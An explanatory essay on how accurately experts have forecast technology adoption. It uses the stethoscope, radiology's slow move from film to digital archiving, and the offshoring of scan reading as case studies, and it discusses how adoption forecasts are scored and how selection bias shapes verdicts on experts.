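# How well leading experts have predicted the adoption of technology in their own fields

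## What is an expert adoption forecast, and how is one scored?

An expert adoption forecast is a public prediction, by a leading practitioner of a field or builder of a technology, about whether and when people will start using that technology. John Forbes, a doctor in Penzance, made an early one about the stethoscope, which the French physician René Laennec had invented. Forbes published an English translation of Laennec's treatise in 1821, and the *London Medical and Physical Journal* printed long passages of his preface in its *Book Reviews* of February 1822. Forbes expected that anyone who gave the method a fair trial would rank it among the greatest discoveries in medicine. But he concluded that doctors would adopt it quickly in only a few cases, and "never generally". He wrote that it took time and troubled both patient and doctor, and he admitted that he found something ludicrous in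 a grave physician listening to a chest through a long tube.

Forbes was right about the stethoscope's worth but wrong about its adoption, since it became standard equipment. A fair score has to assess those two judgments separately.

### Five technologies, mostly from one specialty

Insiders later made forecasts of the same kind about five computing technologies. A picture archiving and communication system (PACS) uses networked computers to store, send and display medical images in place of film. Teleradiology means reading scans somewhere other than where they were taken, for instance from another town at night. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on an image for a radiologist to check. Some writers also use the abbreviation for software that proposes a diagnosis. An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's medical record in digital form. Speech recognition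 turns spoken words into text, and radiologists use it to dictate their reports.

Three of the five belong to radiology, and radiologists were also early users of speech recognition. Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, describe radiology as one of the first specialties to adopt digital technology. Computed tomography (CT) and other digital scanners began to arrive in the 1970s. Departments first printed the digital images on film, then began to stop using film in the late 1990s. Software can store an image file, send it or search it for tumours, so radiologists faced questions about such software years before most other doctors did.

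Lee and Youn examined all 1,430 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list up to the end of 2025 in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Radiology still accounted for 77.5% of those authorised between 2023 and 2025. Earlier researchers attributed this concentration partly to early digitisation, large sets of annotated images and clearly defined tasks. Radiology therefore provides many cases to study, but it is unusual among specialties. Path. for example, went digital more slowly and in a more fragmented way, according to a 2026 *Reply to the Letter to the Editor* by radiologists. Adoption times in radiology are probably shorter than in medicine as a whole.

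### What a forecast can be about, and who makes it

An adoption forecast predicts when a stated share of users will be using a technology, whereas a capability forecast predicts when the technology will be able to do something. A technology can be available while few people use it. Mun and colleagues report that the FDA approved the first CAD system for mammography in 1998, and that at first fewer than 5% of potential users took it up. Lee and Youn give the same warning about their device counts, writing that "authorization is not adoption".

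Some forecasts try to identify the bottleneck, the obstacle that sets the pace of adoption. Agrawal, Erickson and Kahn (2016) recount in *Imaging Informatics* that many speakers at the first major PACS meeting, in California in 1982, said the technology would need common standards for digital images. A forecast like this can be right even if it gives no date or a wrong one.

Other forecasts concern second-order effects, the consequences of adoption beyond the intended one. In a history of the field in Applied Radiology, a radiologist recalls that when the first filmless hospital opened in Baltimore in 1993, pundits feared that letting emergency doctors call up images themselves might mean the "end of radiology". Instead, the number of images to read grew. The average CT examination contained 82 images in 1999 and 679 in 2010, according to Mun and colleagues.

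The forecasters also come in two kinds. A domain insider is a leading practitioner in the field that would adopt the technology, such as a radiologist. A technology insider is a leading builder of the technology, such as a speech researcher. One hypothesis is that they make different mistakes. The radiologist knows the working day and who pays for what, but may judge a tool by its present faults. The builder knows how fast the tool is improving, but may never have watched anyone try to use it during a busy workday. Some people fit both descriptions. Laennec was both a practising physician and the inventor of the stethoscope, and Forbes, who largely shared his opinion of it, still made allowance for "the natural partiality of a discoverer".

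### Why "adopted" has several dates

New technologies seldom spread at a steady rate. A few users start, the number climbs steeply, and then growth slows as only the reluctant remain. Plotted against time, the share of users makes an S. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where A(t) is the share using the technology in year t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and m is the year in which the share reaches half of K. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, so if r is 0.3 it lasts nearly fifteen.

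*Adoption of telemedicine* (Zanaboni and Wootton, 2012) collects evidence that hospitals adopt technology along an S-curve. It relies mainly on a study by Russell of five innovations, including the intensive care unit and the recovery room, in US hospitals between 1953 and 1974. All five fitted the S-curve but spread at different speeds, and larger hospitals started earlier and moved faster. In New York State, the CT scanner spread much faster than an automated blood-chemistry analyser, although it cost more and faced more regulation. Zanaboni and Wootton infer that advantage to the user matters most and that regulation slows adoption only slightly, which is a reason to check before naming law or price as the bottleneck.

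A related formula, the Bass model, separates people who adopt on their own initiative from those who copy others. *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China* fitted it to hospital surveys from China and the United States and got a close match in all but one group of hospitals. Matching past data is easier than forecasting well, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth and gives very little information about where adoption will level off.

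A technology's first use, its adoption by half of users and its adoption by nearly all of them can be decades apart. Developers described speech recognition for radiology in the mid-1980s, but it came into widespread use only in the late 1990s, according to the Applied Radiology history. Even "fully adopted" is ambiguous. Zanaboni and Wootton use the phrase once a majority of potential users employ an innovation. Teleradiology had met that test by 2003, when two-thirds of US radiology practices reported using it, but it had not been fully adopted in the literal sense.

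Whether a technology counts as adopted also depends on whether one measures purchases or use. The Malaysian government spent US$5.5 million on a national telemedicine system, but health professionals handled only a few hundred cases on it before the project went back for re-planning.

### Scoring

A forecast needs to be resolvable, meaning that two strangers who check it later would agree on whether it came true. An adoption forecast must therefore name a technology, a population, a share of that population and a resolution date, when someone will check it. Much of what experts say about the future doesn't meet this standard. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a panel of prominent AI researchers who mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off, a claim too vague to score. Yudkowsky asked them to name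 the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Two of them gave answers specific enough to score, naming a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any and a score of 80 to 90% on a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to.

The wording of a question also affects the forecast. Yudkowsky cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset, asked instead about every *task*, gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

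Once the statement is clear, the basic score is the date error, which is the year the event happened minus the year forecast. A positive error means the forecast was too early, and a negative error means it was too late. In an invented example, a radiologist writes in 1990 that "by 2000, hospitals will be using bedside scanners". Later surveys show that the first hospital started using them in 1993, and that a tenth of hospitals were using them in 1998, half in 2006 and nine-tenths in 2014.

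| What "hospitals will be using" might mean (invented figures) | Year it happened | Date error, in years |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hospital | 1993 | −7 |
| Half of hospitals | 2006 | +6 |
| Nine hospitals in ten | 2014 | +14 |

The same forecast can be scored as seven years too cautious or fourteen years too bold, depending on the adoption threshold, which its author never gave. A scorer should set the threshold from the original wording before looking at the outcome, and report the range of results if the wording allows several thresholds. The error in years also doesn't show how far ahead the forecaster was predicting. A six-year error is large for a two-year forecast but modest for a thirty-year one.

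A forecast of "never" has no date error because it names no year. It is refuted once the share passes the threshold, but it can't be confirmed, however long we wait. If a sceptic in the invented case had written that half of hospitals would never buy the scanner, the sensible entry would be "wrong, refuted in 2006". Leaving such answers out of an average because they have no date error makes the pessimists look more accurate than they were.

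*Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* used survey data from 2006 to 2014 to project adoption to 2035, and most of that projection cannot be scored yet. If a forecast for 2020 has still not come true in 2026, its date error is already at least +6 years, and a scorer should record that figure as a minimum. Dropping overdue forecasts hides the worst over-optimism. Among recent long-range forecasts, counting only the settled ones makes forecasters look too pessimistic, because a forecast for 2040 can be settled today only if the event came early.

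A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a probability forecast was. These forecasts are judged on calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts from the same person or group.

### How the choice of cases shapes the verdict

Most people know expert forecasts through lists of famous blunders, and the lists are unreliable. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) attributes to the physicist Lord Kelvin the prediction "X-rays will prove to be a hoax" and dates it to 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays. On 17 January 1896 Kelvin wrote to Röntgen that he had been "very much astonished and delighted" on reading the paper. According to BBVA OpenMind, Kelvin was among the scientists who at first suspected a hoax and then came round. If so, his doubt lasted a few weeks at most and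 concerned a discovery already made, so it was not a forecast. The same list wrongly attributes to him a claim in 1900 that physics had nothing new left to discover. His famous lecture that year drew attention to a deep contradiction in the physics of the day.

Genuine quotations also lose context. Forbes wrote "never generally", but he expected faster adoption in hospitals and the armed forces, where the obstacles he described scarcely existed, and hoped that general practice would follow. He was not yet eminent when he wrote it, and the 1822 reviewer remarked that "personally, we know nothing" of him. According to Med-Chi's *Sir John Forbes*, he later became a leader of his profession and physician to the royal household.

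An exchange about nuclear physics shows how much a judgment of experts' forecasts depends on which forecasts are selected. In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, but that their track record is too poor to risk lives on its being impossible. He cited Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the harnessing of atomic energy as "moonshine" just before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and three years later oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky had used the same cases, and both men added Wilbur Wright, who is supposed to have said in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also argued that an expert who cannot see how to do something feels much the same whether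 it is fifty years away or two.

Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020) re-examined these cases. Rutherford's dismissal irritated Szilard into looking for a way round it, which explains why the two events came so close together. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent, and events with that probability should happen one time in ten. Wright's remark comes from his own 1908 speech, and he may have polished the memory or made the original remark in frustration without meaning it as a prediction. Ord had put much of this in his footnotes, and Aird largely agreed with his conclusion.

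A reader replied to Aird that an expert who says "remote" and means ten per cent misleads the public as surely as one who is wrong. That is fair if the question is whether to rely on such statements. Judging how well Fermi estimated, however, depends on the number he meant, and a single estimate is not enough to judge him by.

Aird's more damaging point is that people found the four cases by looking for failures. Suppose, to invent figures again, that the archives hold a thousand expert forecasts about technology. If experts are wrong 1% of the time, there are ten failures to find, and if they are wrong 99% of the time, there are 990. Someone who needs four will succeed either way, so the four cases are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. Another reader offered a partial answer, arguing that if history contains only about a hundred technologies as important as flight and nuclear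 weapons, two surprises among them mean that such surprises happen at least 2% of the time.

Ord's claim still holds, because a few clear failures are enough to show that confident denials can fail badly. A claim about how often experts fail, or in which direction, needs a set of forecasts chosen by a rule before the results were known, such as every answer to a given survey. Statistical studies try to use such sets. Case histories cannot show how often experts fail, but they can show whether a forecaster was wrong about the date, the obstacle or the consequence.

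Even with a clean sample, a forecast can be hard to score because it can change the outcome it describes. Szilard's reaction to Rutherford is the famous example, and Forbes is a milder one. By 1835 his translation, *A Treatise on the Diseases of the Chest, and on Mediate Auscultation*, had reached a fourth edition, and a reviewer credited it with making the method known and used in Britain, though prejudice still stood in the method's way. Forbes had done more than almost anyone there to make his own forecast wrong, but a simple score would record only the error.

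## When did radiologists expect film to disappear, and when did it?

Most people who gave a date for the end of X-ray film expected it too soon, unlike Forbes, who underestimated how far the stethoscope would spread.

Radiologists had good reason to want film gone, because a sheet of film can be in only one place and everyone looking after a patient wants to see it at the same time. *Radiology Systems of the Nineties* (Lodwick and Taaffe, 1988) described departments with poorly run film libraries, where people lost or stole sheets and treatment was delayed. Gwilym Lodwick, who had run radiology at the University of Missouri for more than twenty years, and Jaime Taaffe called this the most difficult problem in the specialty. A picture archiving and communication system (PACS) would solve it, because any number of doctors can open the same stored image at once.

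### The forecasts

Peter Staff recalls in *CR vs. DR* (2002) that people have predicted the end of film since at least 1979, when the billionaire Bunker Hunt and other speculators drove up the price of silver, which film contains. That same year, Heinz Lemke, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin, published one of the first descriptions of a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). He later admitted, in Diagnostic Imaging's *History validates PACS' contribution to radiology*, that he had expected to build one within five years, with what proved to be a fraction of the money he needed.

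The most precise dates came from the University of Arizona, where the radiologist Paul Capp and the physicist Sol Nudelman planned to run a thirteen-room department without film. Capp's group published an outline in 1981 and a three-part study in July 1982. In the first part, Nudelman, Fisher and colleagues (1982) described the department unit by unit. In the second, *A study of photoelectronic-digital radiology*, Nudelman, Healy and Capp (1982) estimated that over ten years digital equipment would be significantly cheaper than film, despite its high installation cost. Provided that diagnostic accuracy held up, they expected the change from film to begin by 1987, accelerate rapidly by 1992 and be complete by 2002.

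In an article first published in 1986, Lodwick and Taaffe wrote that more than a quarter of radiological examinations were already digital in origin, because CT and magnetic resonance scanners build their images by computer. They described a leading hypothesis that once the share reached half, cost and efficiency would push hospitals into a mass conversion from film that would then continue on its own. The halfway point might come by the early 1990s, they wrote, and hospitals that bought equipment without planning for it could face great economic stress.

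In 1989 Richard Dawood, who was studying digital displays in London, published an article in the *BMJ* titled "Radiology about to go digital". The title sounds confident, but "about to" is too vague to establish when the prediction would have been wrong.

A year later, Beard, Parrish and Stevenson (1990) estimated the costs more carefully in *A Cost Analysis of Film Image Management and Four PACS*. They calculated when a PACS would become cheaper than film for hospitals of five sizes, from 15,000 to 125,000 procedures a year. They listed the equipment each hospital would need and its cost in 1990. Computer hardware had halved in price about every five years for two decades, so they halved the equipment cost for a system bought in 1995 and halved it again for 2000. They assumed film costs would rise with inflation, at 5% a year. Then they spread the purchase over five years at 10% interest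 and compared the annual costs. With a PACS, a hospital doing 100,000 procedures a year would need one film clerk instead of thirteen and one film developer instead of eighteen, but it would have to buy 116 workstations.

Beard and colleagues forecast that, with a fast network, PACS would cost less than film in 1995 for hospitals doing more than 60,000 procedures a year, and in 2000 for those doing more than 15,000. With a slower network, the thresholds were 80,000 and 30,000. These cost forecasts predict adoption only if cost was what held it back. The model also assumed a PACS that had been running for some years, so it left out the expense and disruption of switching from film.

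### The doubters

In *A Skeptical Look At A (DIGITAL) Sacred Cow* (1984), the medical physicist Joel Gray, Karsell and colleagues wrote that clinicians would not accept a digital system unless its images were at least as good as film, its cost was similar and it was just as easy to use. They wondered whether hospitals would ever rely solely on digital systems to take, view and store images if those systems only matched film and brought no significant extra benefit.

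In December 1984 Gray's group published "Total Digital Radiology: Is It Feasible? Or Desirable?". According to PACS History's *Links to Additional Information*, G. W. Seeley and colleagues replied with "An Alternative View" in February 1985, and Gray responded the same month. Two years later Seeley's group published a paper on the spatial resolution that a total digital department would require. The doubts had also reached Britain, where "Diagnostic imaging, a 'parallel' discipline" (*British Journal of Radiology*, 1985) cited Gray and called for critical discussion of whether existing technology could provide a reliable digital department.

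Robert Hindel, manager of advanced planning at Philips Medical Systems, made one of the more cautious forecasts, although his company marketed a PACS developed by AT&T. In *The Impact of Image Storage Organization on the Effectiveness of PACS*, Hindel (1990) added up the image data that a large American hospital produced per bed in a year. Ordinary X-rays, such as chest and bone pictures, accounted for 70% of it and CT for only 4%. He concluded that a completely filmless PACS would be difficult to implement. The early dates for film's disappearance came from the radiologists in Arizona and Boston.

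### When film went

The first systems were a disappointment. St Mary's Hospital in London planned to install a PACS in 1985, but the government withdrew the money when it realised that essential hardware and software were still in development. In the late 1980s, by Lemke's recollection, a PACS linking two Berlin hospitals cost around DM 9 million, when a CT scanner cost about DM 2 million. American buyers had been eager for the early products, but these "failed miserably" because they were slow and far too expensive, the consultant Michael Cannavo wrote in Diagnostic Imaging's *PACS market must overcome past hype* (1995). General Electric and IBM abandoned their joint product in 1992. Together with AT&T, they had invested $150 million in PACS, with little or no return.

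The first hospitals to replace film had unusual advantages. The Danube Hospital in Vienna opened in 1991 with Europe's first filmless radiology department, and because the hospital was new, it had no film department to convert. The Veterans Affairs hospital in Baltimore followed in 1993. By May 1994 three American military hospitals had finished their initial move to digital images, according to *Transitioning process of a film-based radiology department to direct digital imaging* (Romlein, Weiser and colleagues, 1994). Hammersmith Hospital in London, which won full government backing in 1990, was entirely filmless by the spring of 1996.

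Ordinary hospitals were slow to adopt PACS. Diagnostic Imaging's *Slow growth of large-scale PACS frustrates long-suffering vendors* (1996) reported that experts had been predicting a take-off since the early 1980s, yet until about 1994 PACS had been confined to a few specialised military uses, and only teleradiology had sold steadily. The market had missed its growth forecasts so often that vendors were reluctant to publish their sales. The article put 1995 sales at $285 million, while one consultancy's figures, which used a different definition of PACS, implied roughly $470 million. A reviewer in AuntMinnie's *PACS: A Guide to the Digital Revolution* recalled that for nearly two decades people could get a laugh by saying that PACS was the technology of the future and always would be.

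Reading scans without film spread quickly around 2000. *Radiology embraces filmless solutions*, in Diagnostic Imaging, reports a survey of 3,000 American imaging sites by the research firm IMV. Radiologists made the primary diagnosis without film in about 28% of procedures, three times the share in 1998. About 40% of sites had given up film for at least some types of scan, but only 7% had given it up altogether. The article is undated, but it places the survey three decades after the arrival of CT, which means the early 2000s.

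The change could be very fast where one authority ran many hospitals. Pohjonen, Kauppinen and Ahovuo counted two filmless hospitals in the Helsinki region at the end of 2000, 18 in 2002 and 21 in 2003.

There is less evidence about the last stage of PACS adoption. Mun and colleagues wrote in 2021 that X-ray films were gone and that PACS managed all radiological images, but this was practitioners' testimony, not a survey. *Current Status of the Adoption, Utilization and Helpfulness of Health Information Systems* (2019) reports that, of 4,308 doctors in South Korea whose workplace had a PACS, 93.9% used it (96.5% in hospitals and 87.9% in clinics). These figures don't cover workplaces without a PACS.

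These outcomes are enough to score the forecasts that had dates, though several scores depend on which event one counts.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Date error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemke, 1979, as he recalled it: a PACS built | 1984 | Berlin system in the late 1980s; Europe's first filmless department in 1991 | about +4, or +7 |
| Nudelman and colleagues, 1982: change from film begins | 1987 | First filmless department in 1991; general conversion from the late 1990s | +4, or about +10 |
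| Nudelman and colleagues: change accelerates rapidly | 1992 | Filmless reading in the US tripled after 1998 | about +6 |
| Nudelman and colleagues: change complete | 2002 | Far from complete in the early 2000s; complete by 2021 | between +1 and +19 |
| Lodwick and Taaffe, 1986: mass conversion | early 1990s | Late 1990s | about +5 |

Every forecast was too early. Counting from the date of each forecast, the general conversion took about twice as long as Lodwick and Taaffe predicted, and about three times as long as the Arizona group predicted it would take to start. The Arizona group did better on the shape of the change, predicting a slow start, a rapid middle and a long finish, which is roughly what happened.

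Gray's side was right that radiologists should not abandon film in 1985. A prediction that they would never abandon it would have been wrong, but Gray's argument was conditional on digital systems bringing no significant extra benefit, and they eventually brought several.

### What held it up

The forecasters named most of the obstacles correctly. They were much worse at guessing how long each one would last.

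CT scans are digital from the start, but ordinary X-rays were recorded on film. Lodwick and Taaffe thought the likely solution was a Fuji technology now called computed radiography. A reusable plate replaces the film and stores the exposure, and a laser then reads it out as a digital image. Hospitals could therefore keep their existing X-ray machines. Lodwick and Taaffe's halfway point depended on such plates. By Hindel's figures, ordinary X-rays made up 124 of every 181 procedures, so converting everything else would have brought the digital share to no more than 31%.

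Most PACS buyers did choose the plates over more expensive detectors that produce a digital image directly, according to a Fuji representative in AuntMinnie's *CR, DR vendors debate digital x-ray methods at SCAR meeting*. But replacing film room by room was slow. At Massachusetts General Hospital, where Lodwick and Taaffe had worked, Diagnostic Imaging later found the conversion still unfinished after about eight years.

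Experts expected digital images to be hard to store. Hindel estimated that a 500-bed hospital would produce about 1,250 gigabytes a year, an enormous quantity in 1990. The options he considered included an optical disc for each patient, which would take some 30,000 discs a year, and a mechanical jukebox, which would take 625. He recommended limiting the number of X-rays that a hospital took digitally. As late as 1996, *The full-scale PACS archive* (Nissenmeyer, Fink and colleagues) found no satisfactory online archive. Storage later became less of a problem. *End of an Era* (Avrin and Urbania) reports that the department at the University of California, San Francisco spends more each year on salaries for its PACS support staff than on buying storage.

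The growth of image data, once an obstacle to replacing film, became a reason to do it. Hindel had counted CT as a trivial 4% of the load. Avrin and Urbania think that CT triggered the widespread adoption of PACS, because newer scanners with several rows of detectors produced more images per study than anyone could handle on film. They also found it impractical to run film and digital systems side by side, which is close to Lodwick and Taaffe's reasoning. But the 1986 forecast was based on the share of examinations that were digital, while the pressure came from the number of images in each examination.

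Lodwick and Taaffe called the display the most problematic part of the system. They wanted a screen of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels that responded in under half a second, and they insisted that it work at least as well as the light boxes radiologists used for film. No display on the market met the need, and the prototypes were prohibitively expensive.

In 1989 Dawood announced that radiology was about to go digital. Two years later, in *New technology in radiological diagnosis*, Dawood (1991) named display quality as one of the limits on digital radiology. In January 1994 Dawood and colleagues reported on the display system at St Mary's, the first commercially available one in a British radiology department. According to the British Institute of Radiology's *1990s radiology*, the results were not acceptable for the primary diagnosis of abnormalities on plain films. Lemke attributes more of the delay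 to habit. He argues that nobody would have developed film if Röntgen had shown his first images on a screen of 500 by 500 pixels. Habit surely mattered, but Dawood's result shows that radiologists also had evidence for distrusting the screens of the early 1990s.

Each manufacturer stored and sent images in its own format, so connecting a scanner to another company's display meant building a special interface. A hospital system with ten makes of scanner and five of display might need fifty interfaces, but only fifteen, one for each make, if they all followed one standard. Speakers at the 1982 PACS meeting had foreseen the need for a shared standard, and the American College of Radiology and the manufacturers' association, NEMA, formed a joint committee in 1983. They published a first standard in 1985, but it described a direct connection over a cable no longer than fifteen metres.

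Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM) 3.0, the version that became the basis for hospital networks, was approved in late 1993. At the time, Cannavo counted fewer than 200 recently sold systems that fully complied with it and more than 7,000 working scanners that probably never would. He predicted that people would probably always regard DICOM as well-intentioned but hard to implement. A year later, Diagnostic Imaging's editors reported that customers now required DICOM support, although most companies still implemented it badly. The insiders had identified this problem before they built any large system, but solving it took more than a decade.

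A PACS needed links to hospital records because an image is of little use without a record of whose it is and why a doctor ordered it. Lodwick and Taaffe explained that a PACS would have to exchange data with the radiology department's own computer and with the hospital's, and by 1988 a working group of the standards committee had started on the problem. According to Applied Radiology, the US Department of Defense became fully filmless years later than it might have, partly because its PACS had no interface to an electronic medical record.

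Beard and colleagues assumed that film costs would keep rising, but film companies saw PACS as a threat and cut their prices, according to the consultants' account in *PACS is about more than Pictures*. Savings on materials and labour were then no longer enough to justify buying PACS. The prospect of cheaper digital systems thus helped keep film competitive.

The model also underestimated equipment prices. Technology Marketing Group, a consultancy, asked 200 radiology administrators what they had paid for equipment in 1994, and Cannavo published the averages. These can be compared with the prices that Beard and colleagues had assumed for a 1995 system on a slow network.

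| Component | Assumed for 1995 | Average paid in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's viewing station | $10,510 to $88,672, depending on type | $92,500 |
| Reader for digital X-ray plates | $70,000 | $205,000 |
| Optical-disc archive | $177,000 | $172,000 |

The products may not match exactly, and Beard and colleagues had warned that adding marketing costs and profit might double the price of a workstation. Still, the archive estimate was almost exactly right, while the others were far too low. Prices were falling faster than the model assumed, with viewing stations down 73% in two years, but from a much higher level.

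The omission Lemke most regrets is how physicians' work would change, which got only a sentence or two in his 1979 report. He later concluded that the pioneers should have redesigned the department's work before introducing the technology. Unlike a new scanner, a PACS changes how everyone in the department works, and nobody can opt out of it, even for a morning. Axis Imaging News pointed out that departments found it hard to convert anything outside radiology, because film was so convenient for surgeons and referring physicians and remote viewing was so costly to set up.

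### What PACS changed besides film

The Arizona group and Beard's had both justified digital radiology on cost. By 1996, hospitals were buying the best-selling systems mainly to make radiologists, referring doctors and other staff more productive, and only secondarily to save on film. Beard and colleagues had mentioned productivity gains but judged them very hard to quantify. Their model, the most careful forecast of the period, therefore held radiologists' output constant and left out their time. Film savings were still substantial, and at Massachusetts General they came to millions of dollars over five years.

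It is hard to say how much faster radiologists became. CT examinations grew many times larger over the same years, so a count of examinations per radiologist would miss much of the extra work. CancerNetwork's *Physicians Baltimore VA say they prefer filmless radiology system* reports that after three filmless years at the Baltimore hospital, 78% of the medical and surgical staff who answered a survey strongly preferred the new system and 7% still preferred film. The respondents were the doctors who ordered the scans, and they had gained the most because they no longer had to go and find the film.

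Walter Hruby, the Danube Hospital's radiology chairman, said in Diagnostic Imaging's *The last word on PACS* that PACS had grown from viewing stations and an archive into a "workflow engine" that also handled communication inside and outside the hospital. A network could carry images to a radiologist in another building or another country.

Digital images could also go straight to the ward. In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), the physician Robert Wachter describes how this emptied the reading room, where radiologists interpret scans. Medical teams used to go there to look through their patients' films with a radiologist, but most of those visits stopped once the teams could open the images themselves. Radiologists then heard less about the patients, and ward doctors missed out on the radiologists' explanations.

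Radiologists kept their work, which pundits in Baltimore had feared they would lose, but they lost their conversations with referring physicians. Hindel had wanted other doctors to see an image only after the responsible expert had released it, which would have protected the radiologist's authority but would not have kept those doctors visiting. Lodwick and Taaffe had foreseen that every doctor would be able to see the images at the same time, but they still specified a display that let a radiologist interrupt a case, look at images of interest to a referring physician, and easily resume.

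## Did teleradiology move the reading of scans abroad?

Doctors sent X-rays over wires long before hospitals gave up film. In 1959 Albert Jutras linked two Montreal hospitals, five miles apart, with a cable that carried videotaped X-ray examinations, and he proposed a network that would reach doctors' offices. Adrian Thomas, a radiologist and historian, describes two later projects in AuntMinnieEurope's *Teleradiology flourishes from humble beginnings*. In 1970 a Boston team sent 100 chest X-rays over a microwave link, and the remote readers agreed with the original report on 77% of them. In 1976 Lewis Carey in Ontario used a satellite to advise on patients elsewhere in his region. He gave 297 consultations in a little over five months and judged them 90% as effective as looking at the films directly.

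Most of these experimenters wanted to bring a radiologist to a clinic or rural hospital that had none. In 1985 Carey forecast more broadly that access to radiologists "24 hours a day" would bring a level of service that had never been possible. He gave no date, but round-the-clock access was the use that later turned teleradiology into a business.

### The night shift and the forecasts it inspired

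By the early 2000s American emergency departments were ordering far more CT and ultrasound scans, and hospitals needed someone to read them at night. *Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (Levy and Yu, 2006) describes the typical customer for remote reading as a radiology practice at a small hospital with about six urgent scans a night. "Nighthawk" companies, which specialised in this work, charged $50 to $80 for a preliminary reading, according to *Globalization comes to radiology* (Brice, 2003). Six readings a night therefore cost between $110,000 and $175,000 a year. A full-time radiologist cost $275,000 or more and could not have worked every night.

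The companies could also place radiologists where it was daytime. The market leader, Nighthawk Radiology Services of Idaho, had 16 US-trained radiologists in Sydney, who were on course to read more than 300,000 scans in 2003, three times the previous year's total. In Bangalore, Arjun Kalyanpur, who had trained at Yale and Cornell, read scans for as many as 35 American hospitals.

Differences in pay suggested going further and using Indian-trained radiologists to draft reports. American employers were offering radiologists an average of $317,000 a year, while a typical Indian radiologist earned between $15,700 and $21,000. Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, had recruited 12 Indian-trained radiologists to write drafts that American radiologists would check and sign. It planned to have at least 500 by the end of 2005, and its chief executive expected 100 American practices to sign up within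 two years. This forecast is unusual among those about reading scans abroad because it includes both a number and a date, and it came from a company with a service to sell.

Robert Wachter, who later described the emptying of the reading room, argued in *The "Dis-location" of U.S. Medicine* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, February 2006) that digital images had separated taking a scan from interpreting it. He expected local doctors to welcome outsourcing at first, because it relieved them of night work. Once it succeeded, he expected administrators to look for other work to send out, such as pathology slides and heart scans. He admitted that medicine's slow record with information technology suggested the change would take decades, but call centres had moved to Bangalore so quickly that he thought the pace "might actually be shockingly rapid". A month later, in *Outsourcing Health Care*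 (2006), he estimated that about 200 hospitals would have emergency CT scans read overseas that night.

The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, included radiology in a much broader forecast in *Offshoring* (2006). He divided services into those that need face-to-face contact and those that can be delivered electronically with little loss of quality, and expected the second kind to face foreign competition however much education the work required. He estimated that two to three times as many American service jobs were vulnerable as there were manufacturing jobs, then about 14 million. He wrote that most physicians had little to fear, but that radiologists' jobs were already beginning to move. Blinder and Wachter did not say when radiology would move abroad or how much of it would, so only the direction and reasoning of their forecasts can be checked.

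James Thrall, radiologist-in-chief at Massachusetts General Hospital and the best-known radiologist to speak on the question, was calmer. He opened the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in December 2004 by telling colleagues that outsourcing would not take their jobs. According to his figures, reported in *U.S. luminary weighs pros and cons of radiology outsourcing* (Brice, 2005), up to 30% of group practices used teleradiology outside normal hours, and at most 15% of that work went abroad. He estimated that no more than 100 radiologists were reading American scans from abroad, fewer than three of them in India, when the United States had 30,000 radiologists.

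Thrall had learned how hard it was to move the work. His department had tested a link to Bangalore and planned to send its own Boston staff there to run a night service, but nobody would go, even on a Boston salary. The project still made the front page of the *New York Times*, and by his account every radiology trainee in the country thought he was destroying their careers.

### Why Levy and Goelman expected the work to stay

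Frank Levy, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague Ari Goelman made the opposing case in a 2005 working paper, "Offshoring and Radiology". The radiologist Howard Forman had written about offshoring and considered it a serious threat. In 2006, after going through their argument point by point, he concluded in *Offshoring, teleradiology, and the future of our specialty* that the threat would become immediate only if American regulation and markets changed dramatically.

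Part of the argument was legal. Anyone reading an American scan needed a licence from the state where the patient was scanned, privileges at the hospital, malpractice insurance and insurers' approval. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, would not pay for readings done abroad. Nighthawk companies worked around this by selling preliminary readings to radiology practices, whose own radiologists read the scans again in the morning and billed for them.

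Levy also thought that reading scans was poorly suited to being sent abroad. Companies can easily move a task that follows written rules, because they can teach the rules quickly and check the results by sampling. Radiologists learn from thousands of cases to recognise patterns that nobody has managed to put into rules. Buyers who cannot easily check the work rely on credentials, and a surgeon about to operate wants to know the person who read the scan.

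Having scans read abroad could save little money. Levy and Yu estimated that the reader received 15 to 20% of Medicare's payment for a CT or MRI scan, and the scanner's owner received the rest. Even a foreign radiologist working for free would therefore have cut the bill by a fifth at most. Radiology groups also usually decided whether to send scans out, and they had good reason to outsource only the night work.

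India also had few radiologists to spare. Its professional association counted 5,500 for 1.08 billion people, and at least a third of them held a lower diploma that did not include a residency. If all the others had switched from Indian patients to American ones, they would have equalled about one-seventh of the American workforce. Accredited programmes were adding only 256 a year. Kalyanpur (2008), writing from Bangalore in *Radiology in India*, made a similar point. He expected teleradiology to bring specialist reading to remote parts of India over the next decade, much as the early experimenters had wanted for their own countries.

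One of the two Indian companies that Levy and Yu studied failed to recruit American-certified radiologists, so it offered hospitals fully trained Indian radiologists as "virtual residents". It reasoned that American trainees also read scans at night before they are certified. The company ran the service for several months, could not get malpractice insurance, and gave up.

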